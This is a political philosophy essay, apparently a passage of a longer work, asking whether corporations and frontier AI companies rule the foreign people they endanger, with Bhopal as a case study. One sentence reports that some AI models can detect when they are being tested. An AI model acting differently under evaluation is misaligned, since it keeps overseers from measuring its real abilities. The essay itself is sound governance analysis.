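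Kate Macdonald and Terry Macdonald apply this approach to corporations in *Democracy in a Pluralist Global Order* (2011). They argue that global democracy can start with people controlling the many separate bodies that already hold power. Some other theorists think it must begin with sovereign global institutions, which people could later bring under representative control. The Macdonalds' case study of supply chains draws on the clothing and coffee industries and on evidence from Nicaragua. A seamstress there may work for a local factory and have no contract with the American brand that sells the clothes. But the prices the brand pays the factory and the deadlines it sets can limit her wages and affect how long she has to work.

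The Macdonalds propose a form of representation that gives workers influence through continuing processes of authorisation and accountability and does not depend on elections. They say that published information must be within reach of the people who need it, given their time, money, education and access to technology. They do not claim that such arrangements could completely replace state regulation, and some of their reforms would need new laws in the countries where companies incorporate or sell their goods.

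Their evidence also shows how hard it is to decide who speaks for a group. In disputes at Nicaraguan factories, two union confederations opposed each other, and the unions clashed with María Elena Cuadra, an influential women's organisation. A brand that wanted to answer to the workers would first have had to choose which of these groups to listen to.

The case study supports the idea that companies have power over people they do not employ. It is weaker evidence of power over people who receive no orders, because the seamstress takes orders from a factory that has to satisfy the brand. The brand's demands reach her through the factory, much as the East India Company's reached Bengali villagers through the nawab's officials. By contrast, a company that endangers strangers may give them no orders, either directly or through anyone else.

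### Who belongs to the affected group

Brandi praises Macdonald's book but doubts the model would work in practice. Each donor to an NGO would have to find out who the NGO's stakeholders were and ask them what conditions to attach to the money. Macdonald admits this could be too expensive and suggests that donors instead consult stakeholders jointly, across a whole region or field of work. Brandi questions whether this would be feasible.

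Identifying the people affected would be harder still with dangers. A clothing factory has a list of its workers, but who a chemical leak harms depends on its size and which way the water flows. A small leak might reach one village, and a large one every town down to the sea. If the plant consults only the village, it leaves out most of the people who would suffer in the worst accident. If it consults everyone who could conceivably suffer, the group becomes enormous, and most of its members have very little at stake. Somebody also has to draw the boundary before the group can decide anything, and that should not be the company.

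In *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* (2017), Macdonald argues that theorists have focused too much on who should belong to a democratic group and should also ask what the group could do. People can govern themselves only if they have institutions that can carry out their decisions, so she favours democratic control of many existing bodies, including some that are not states. Her argument helps identify what a group could control, such as a brand's buying policy, but does not settle whether a particular village belongs to the group.

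Macdonald also uses "public power" differently in this article. In her book it meant power that constrains people's autonomy, but here it means the institutional capacity to carry out a group's decisions. In the newer sense, a company's ability to endanger people would probably not be public power, although its ability to set and enforce safety rules might be.

Brandi has two further doubts. Universal suffrage gives a poor voter as many votes as a rich one, but nothing similar protects poor stakeholders, who may lack the time or education to take part. And stakeholders with incompatible interests may never agree. If they don't, Macdonald would let representatives of states decide, so a significant part of her model depends on the governments it was supposed to supplement. A country with little influence over other governments would gain little from this part.

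### Authority that nobody granted

Erman and Furendal are more sceptical about companies. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they distinguish several kinds of authority. AI companies have epistemic authority because others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI. OpenAI and DeepMind, for instance, publish research that informs regulation. AI companies also have market authority, which lets them influence economic and political decisions. Erman and Furendal reserve moral authority for organisations whose mission is to promote aims that people generally consider good, such as AlgorithmWatch, an NGO that campaigns for the ethical use of algorithms. They do not credit companies with moral authority, though an AI company might claim such a mission too.

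None of these forms of authority gives anyone a right to decide on other people's behalf. That right needs authorisation. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, Erman and Furendal (2023) describe authorisation as a chain in which citizens authorise a parliament by electing it, and the parliament can then delegate some of its power to an agency. Erman and Furendal compare the European Union's AI rules with Microsoft's internal ones. The two sets of principles sounded much alike, and Microsoft's might matter more for how AI develops. But EU citizens could trace the Union's rules back to their own votes, whereas nobody had authorised Microsoft. So Erman and Furendal think Microsoft's rules lack legitimacy, however good the rules are.

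States can also delegate authority to bodies that are not states. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal expect states to delegate authority to such organisations much more readily than to companies. At most, they hope companies will become "agents of democracy", which support values such as transparency and accountability but have no right to decide for others.

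Macdonald would let the people affected authorise a body without going through a state. Suppose the chemical works asked the people downstream each year what it could discharge and always did as they said. Macdonald would see this as a start on democratic control. Erman and Furendal would probably see a company behaving well, because passing on people's concerns does not give a company the authority to act for them. Their view guards against companies that choose their own stakeholders and then claim to speak for them, but it offers less to people whose own state is undemocratic or has no influence over the company. The EU's rules also fall short of Erman and Furendal's standard that the people affected should take part as equals, because the rules affect people outside Europe who cannot trace them to any vote of their own.

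Erman and Furendal's argument concerns legitimacy, so it cannot show that companies do not rule. They do count companies' internal guidelines as part of the governance of AI, but those guidelines are instructions to a company's own staff on how to build its products. Other people live with the results without having to follow the guidelines.

### What the theories make of the same danger

Suppose a company keeps a deadly virus in a laboratory outside a town. Its directors know the danger, and they alone decide how much to spend on containment. No inspector visits, and no court would hear a complaint. Nobody in the town works for the company or buys anything from it, and the virus has never escaped.

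| Theory | What the company has | Is it rule, or a wrong? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Anderson | Power to harm, but no government over the town | Not rule; may be wrong for other reasons | Outside the theory |
| Pettit | Domination, if it can endanger the townspeople's basic liberties at will | A wrong short of rule | Laws that check the company |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm | A dominating power to impose risk | A wrong short of rule, even if no virus escapes | Outside checks and a role for the people at risk |
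| Macdonald, in her 2008 book | Public power, if the danger constrains the townspeople's autonomy | A reason for public control, whether or not it is rule | Control by the people affected |
| Erman and Furendal | Perhaps epistemic or market authority, but no authorisation | No right to decide for the town | Rules from bodies that voters have authorised |

Macdonald comes closest to treating the company as a government, because she would have the townspeople control it much as citizens control a state. But people can be entitled to control a danger without being ruled by whoever creates it. Towns regulate vicious dogs, for example, though nobody thinks the owners govern their neighbours.

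The company would begin to govern the town if it used the danger to get its way. Suppose the directors said they would improve containment only if the council cut the company's taxes. This would be an order backed by a penalty, and the council might well obey. The directors might not even have to make the demand. If councillors believed that the company took more care of friendly towns, they would have the same reason to please the directors as the slave has to please his master. But if nothing the townspeople do affects the directors' decisions about containment, the townspeople are in danger without having anyone to obey.

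## Does a frontier AI company rule the foreign publics it endangers?

A company can put people in danger without giving them anyone to obey. It may still seem too weak to say that it merely endangers them. Anthropic's leaders decide how much risk to run, the schoolteacher in Malawi lives with the result, and she has no part in the decision. That sounds a good deal like being ruled. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

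1. A frontier AI company's decisions help to fix the risk of catastrophe that people in other countries bear.
2. Those people cannot leave, refuse or contest the decisions.
3. Unchecked power of this kind over people's basic interests is rule.
4. Whoever rules people must answer to them.

If all four are true, Anthropic must answer to the schoolteacher, even if its models never hurt anyone.

### Whether one company's decisions change the risk

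If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would go on building much the same systems, but the closure could still reduce the risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent. Now one company closes, its customers and researchers move to the other two, and each survivor's chance rises to 1.3 per cent. The total becomes 1 − 0.987², or 2.58 per cent. The closure has lowered the risk by 0.39 percentage points, much less than the full point the company seemed to add. But if a catastrophe would kill a million people, that reduction still means about 3,900 fewer expected deaths a year.

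Closing could also raise the total risk. If the company that closed was the most careful of the three, and each remaining company's chance rose to 1.6 per cent, the total would be 3.17 per cent. In both cases the company's decision changes the risk, and the first premise requires only that.

A body can also rule people even if another could replace it. The English East India Company's collectors decided what a villager in Bengal had to pay, even though the company's French rival might have taken over if it had left.

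The size of the risk is a harder problem. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the schoolteacher has very little to complain about, but outsiders have no good way to find out what the chance is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts AI with nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, and they don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect. A test of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models can detect that they are being tested. In practice, a company acts mostly on its own estimate of the risk. The first premise is probably true, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much it matters.

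### Whether people abroad can refuse

The schoolteacher can refuse to use Claude, but she would still face the risk, and she cannot move away from it because it is worldwide. It is less clear that nobody can contest the company's decisions on her behalf, because she has a government, and part of a government's job is to protect people from foreign companies. But Malawi has far less power over Anthropic than the European Union does, so the second premise is truer of her than of a teacher in Lyon.

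A government may also fail to protect its people even when it has authority over the source of the danger. India had far more control over Union Carbide's factory in Bhopal than Malawi has over anything Anthropic does, because the factory stood on Indian soil.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 32 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the factory in Bhopal. The wind carried the gas into the huts of poor families who had settled beside the factory, and then across the most crowded parts of the city. Nobody knows how many people died. In *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, Krishnan (2020) gives figures from about 5,200 to 25,000, and reports estimates that the gas reached more than half a million people who survived.

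Union Carbide India Limited owned the factory, and an American parent, the Union Carbide Corporation, owned 50.9 per cent of Union Carbide India. Most of the people in the huts had no dealings with either company, except perhaps buying the subsidiary's Eveready batteries.

How much the parent company decided about the factory is still in dispute. It supplied the basic design in the 1970s and trained 40 of the Indian staff in West Virginia. Its employees carried out three safety audits. In the last, in May 1982, they reported "major" concerns but left the factory's managers to deal with them. Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of large corporations, cited an Indian engineer and reporter who said the parent was responsible for approving and inspecting all the major equipment. Union Carbide answered that Indian engineers had worked out the detailed design, that Indians ran the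 factory, and that the Indian government had limited what foreigners could contribute.

The most damaging claim came from Edward Munoz, a former managing director of the subsidiary. He swore that the parent had decided to store the chemical in large quantities despite his warning that only small amounts were safe. Another former manager denied this and said that Munoz was a paid consultant to one of the victims' lawyers. The civil case ended in a settlement, so no court in that case decided who was right. If Munoz was right, executives in the United States decided how much poison was stored beside the huts, and the first premise was true of them.

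American lawyers began suing within days, and the victims' lawsuits eventually numbered 145. In 1985 India's parliament gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued the parent company in the United States, arguing that India's courts were not equipped for such a case. In *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986), Judge John Keenan dismissed the lawsuits, ruling that India was the more convenient place to hear them. Most of the witnesses and documents were there, and under American precedent a foreigner's choice of an American court "deserves less deference" than an American's. Keenan added that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism", in which an established power imposed its standards on a developing nation.

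This argument is strange because it treats an American trial as a kind of foreign rule, though the Indian government had asked him to keep the case. He did not view the parent company's safety decisions as foreign rule, and said that India had regulated the factory regardless of how much control the parent had.

Keenan dismissed the case on the condition that Union Carbide submit to India's courts, pay whatever they finally awarded, and hand over evidence as American rules require. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987) records that an appeals court upheld the dismissal but struck out the conditions on payment and evidence. By then the Indian government had changed its mind and wanted to proceed at home. Other victims kept suing in the United States. Krishnan counts sixteen more rulings by Keenan on Bhopal up to 2014, and the victims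 ultimately won none of those cases.

In India the government claimed about $3.3 billion and settled in February 1989 for $470 million, roughly a seventh of that. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) explains why the judges approved the settlement. Survivors needed money immediately, and Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or $60 million at the time. The government would have had to collect anything more through American courts, where the company could have argued that India's strict liability rules denied it due process. So the American courts affected what the victims received even after declining to hear their claims.

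The settlement was based on 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries. By October 2022 the official figures were 5,479 deaths and 527,727 minor injuries. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*, the court agreed to review the settlement after widespread protests in 1989 but did not increase the amount. It held in 1991 that if the money ran out, India would have to make up the difference. In 2010 the government sought more money from the company, and in 2023 the court refused. The judges were unwilling to impose "a greater liability on the UCC than it initially agreed to bear", as quoted in *Government of India Curative Petition* by Dow, which bought Union Carbide in 2001. In December 2026 survivors marched to the abandoned factory to demand compensation and medical care, according to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march,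 demand justice* (2026). The New Indian Express's *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reports that they also burned an effigy of Dow.

Bhopal supports the second premise more than one might expect. India had licensed and inspected the factory, and had investigated after one gas leak killed a worker in 1981 and another put at least 25 people in hospital in 1982. It could presumably have closed the factory but did not. After the disaster it took over the victims' claims, so a widow who thought the settlement too small could not reject it and sue for more. Still, she could vote against the politicians who had let the factory operate, while the schoolteacher cannot vote against anyone who let Anthropic operate.

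### Whether unchecked power is rule

The same gas endangered a man working the night shift and a family asleep outside the fence. The subsidiary governed the man because it told him what to do and could dismiss him, but it gave the family no orders. Survivors have long complained that nobody warned them or told them how to protect themselves, so the lack of instructions was part of the wrong.

According to the third premise, the family were subjects too. A defender of the premise can argue that danger makes people act as effectively as orders do. Thousands of people fled their homes in Bhopal that night, at least as quickly as they would have on a governor's orders. Decisions made in California might one day lead Malawi's government to take money from malaria clinics to prepare for an engineered virus. If the schoolteacher's clinic closed as a result, she would be no better off than if a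 foreign ruler had ordered it shut.

This is probably the best reply to the objection that the company commands nobody, and it shows how much a company can change people's lives without telling them to do anything. But a flood also makes people run without commanding them. An order comes from somebody who wants a particular thing done and will punish refusal. Union Carbide did not want people to run through the streets, and Anthropic would not punish Malawi for keeping its clinics open.

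Anthropic claims no authority over Malawians, but that doesn't settle whether it rules them, since a protection gang can govern people without claiming authority over them. The gang does demand obedience, though, and Anthropic demands none from people who have no dealings with it.

States provide a cleaner test of the third premise, because nobody doubts that they rule some people. Between 1966 and 1974, France exploded nuclear bombs in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, and some of the fallout reached New Zealand. New Zealanders had no vote in France and could not avoid the fallout. New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on New Zealand while the case continued, but France tested again that summer. If unchecked power over people's basic interests is rule, then France ruled New Zealand, which hardly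 anyone would say. France endangered both New Zealanders and Polynesians, but it ruled only the Polynesians, who lived under its laws and police.

Another defence of the premise is that AI companies now do something governments normally do. When a health ministry decides how much arsenic drinking water may contain, it decides how much risk a population will bear. Anthropic makes a similar decision when it judges a model safe enough to use or release. However, the ministry governs by telling water companies what to do, while Anthropic's decision binds only its own staff. On a road with no speed limit, each driver decides how much danger to create for pedestrians. The town ought to have a limit, but the drivers do not set one for it by choosing their own speeds. The schoolteacher is in a similar position, since no government that answers to her has limited the risk.

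Finally, a defender could accept that polluters and virus laboratories rule the people they endanger. People can use the word this way, but the East India Company would then count as ruling both the Bengali peasant who paid its taxes and the family in Canton that its opium ruined, and people would need a new word for what it did only to the peasant.

The table compares five people on the points that matter to the argument.

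| Person | Orders | Sanctions | Exit | Standing | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Daily and detailed | Worse hours, lower pay, dismissal | Can resign, often at a high cost | Employment law; usually a vote where the work is | Loss of income, sometimes injury |
| Amazon seller | Rules on prices, refunds and service | Lost visibility, suspension | Can leave, but may find few customers elsewhere | Contract and competition law; appeals within Amazon | Loss of a business |
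| East India Company subject | Taxes and laws | Punishment for not paying | Could flee, leaving neighbours to pay | No vote in Parliament and no say in the Company | Ruin or starvation |
| Bhopal resident, 1984 | None | None | Could move if they knew of the danger and could afford to | A vote in India; a claim that only the government could pursue | Death or lasting illness |
| Foreign non-user of AI | None | None | None from a worldwide danger | Uncertain claims abroad; no vote where the company is based | Possibly mass death, possibly nothing |

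A company's capacity to hurt people doesn't determine whether it rules them. Workers and sellers take orders from companies but usually risk only their income, while Bhopal's residents lost far more to a company that gave them no orders. The third premise therefore fails as a general claim, although an AI company would rule foreigners if it used the danger it posed, or their country's dependence on its models, to make them do what it wanted.

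The fourth premise, that rulers must answer to the people they rule, is more secure, but it cannot establish the conclusion alone. It leaves open whether anyone other than a ruler must also answer to people. New Zealanders had a serious complaint against France without being its subjects. The schoolteacher could likewise have a claim to answers from Anthropic because it endangers her, whether or not it rules her.

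### Writers who come close to the conclusion

Rost goes further than most in treating AI companies' power as a political wrong. The paper assesses six arrangements for governing dangerous technology, including the EU's AI Act, American rules for medical devices and the frontier companies' voluntary commitments. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, most of them from political theory. The voluntary commitments did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and non-domination. Rost takes the last from Pettit and defines it as people's practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. Rost concludes that the companies have an "uncontrolled capacity for interference" in the lives of people affected by their releases. Part of Rost's evidence is that Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025 without consulting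 those people.

The ratings are one analyst's judgements of six cases, as Rost acknowledges, and the standard is demanding. Rost rated no arrangement strong on non-domination, and only the medical device rules adequate. Rost also wrote that no institution could compel a frontier company to change, delay or withdraw a release, but the June export directive and the European Commission's new powers have made that claim out of date. The institutions that hold these powers answer to Americans and Europeans, however, so "failing" may still be the right rating from the schoolteacher's point of view, though Rost does not rate foreign publics separately.

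Even if the rating is right, it shows domination, and on Pettit's theory a company can dominate people without being their government. Rost's question about legitimacy concerns authority over AI systems, and a company can govern a system badly without governing the people the system endangers.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, also reports that some researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without humanity's explicit consent. This view would give the schoolteacher a kind of veto simply because somebody imposes a grave risk on her, without claiming that anybody rules her.

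Companies might answer that they understand the danger better than anyone else. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows more has the right to be in charge. Pope Leo XIV similarly teaches in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), that technical power confers no right to govern. Both points concern legitimacy, so they would defeat an AI company's claim to rule the world because it knew best, but they cannot show that a company already rules. They also apply to decisions short of rule. For example, an engineer who knows more than anyone about a dam does not gain the right to decide how much danger the people in the valley below should accept.

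### What each verdict would require

Suppose Anthropic had reduced the risk almost to nothing, American inspectors supervised it closely, and insurers would pay for any remaining harm. If the company had only endangered the schoolteacher, she would have little left to complain about. If it had dominated her, she could still ask whether she can rely on inspectors who answer to Americans. If it had ruled her, she would still be entitled to a say, because even a careful ruler owes people that. So the three verdicts differ most when a company behaves well. When it behaves badly, many of the same remedies follow from all three, and Anderson's four remedies for workers are useful for testing which ones could help a person with no connection to the company.

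Exit is almost no use to her. The nearest equivalent would be for the company to stop the dangerous work, and she has no way to make it stop.

The rule of law would help the schoolteacher more. Frontier companies write their own published safety frameworks, judge whether they have followed them and can rewrite them. Rost praises an American rule for AI medical devices, under which a manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make without a new review. A regulator could treat an AI company's safety rules in the same way, letting the company tighten them freely but requiring permission to loosen them. This would protect the schoolteacher without anyone consulting her. But an American regulator might give little weight to deaths in Malawi unless Congress told it to count them.

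Bhopal shows that victims need more than a right to compensation. Keenan's three conditions would be a reasonable start if the law imposed them on companies before any accident. A company would have to accept the jurisdiction of the victims' own courts, pay what they awarded and disclose its evidence. It should also have to carry insurance or set aside money within those courts' reach, because Union Carbide's small Indian assets weakened the Bhopal victims' position.

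In 1991 India's judges also called for medical insurance for people who had breathed the gas but had not become ill. It was to cover at least 100,000 of them for eight years, including children born later, with no upper limit on an individual's claim. This is an unusual remedy because it covers people who have so far suffered only a risk. Such insurance would suit a limited accident with an AI model better than a catastrophe, which could ruin the insurers and kill the people they were supposed to pay.

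Whether a company rules people or only endangers them matters most for whether they should have a say in its decisions. AI companies have already asked the public for its views. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and it trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one of the resulting principles, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and it changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has also surveyed 81,000 Claude users.

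These exercises are good evidence that a company can consult people on a large scale and will sometimes change its rules as a result, but poor evidence that outsiders have any influence over the danger. Both rule-making exercises were about how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should build a more powerful model or how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. The first left out foreigners, and the survey of Claude users left out people who don't use Claude. In each case the company was free to ignore the answers.

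A better exercise would choose people by lottery from the whole world, whether or not they used AI. The Global Assembly did this for climate policy in 2021, when it brought together 100 people, mostly online. Malawi, the schoolteacher's country, has about 0.27 per cent of the world's population, so a random group of 100 has slightly less than one chance in four of including any Malawian. A group of 1,000 would include two or three on average. The members could question the company's staff and outside critics about the risk, and the company could promise to answer their recommendations in public.

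If Anthropic only endangers foreigners, an assembly of this kind would be a useful addition to inspection and insurance, and the company could reasonably keep the final decision within legal limits. If it rules them, advice would not be enough, and the assembly or another body representing them would need the power to stop the company from training or releasing a model. None of these public-input exercises gave anyone that power.
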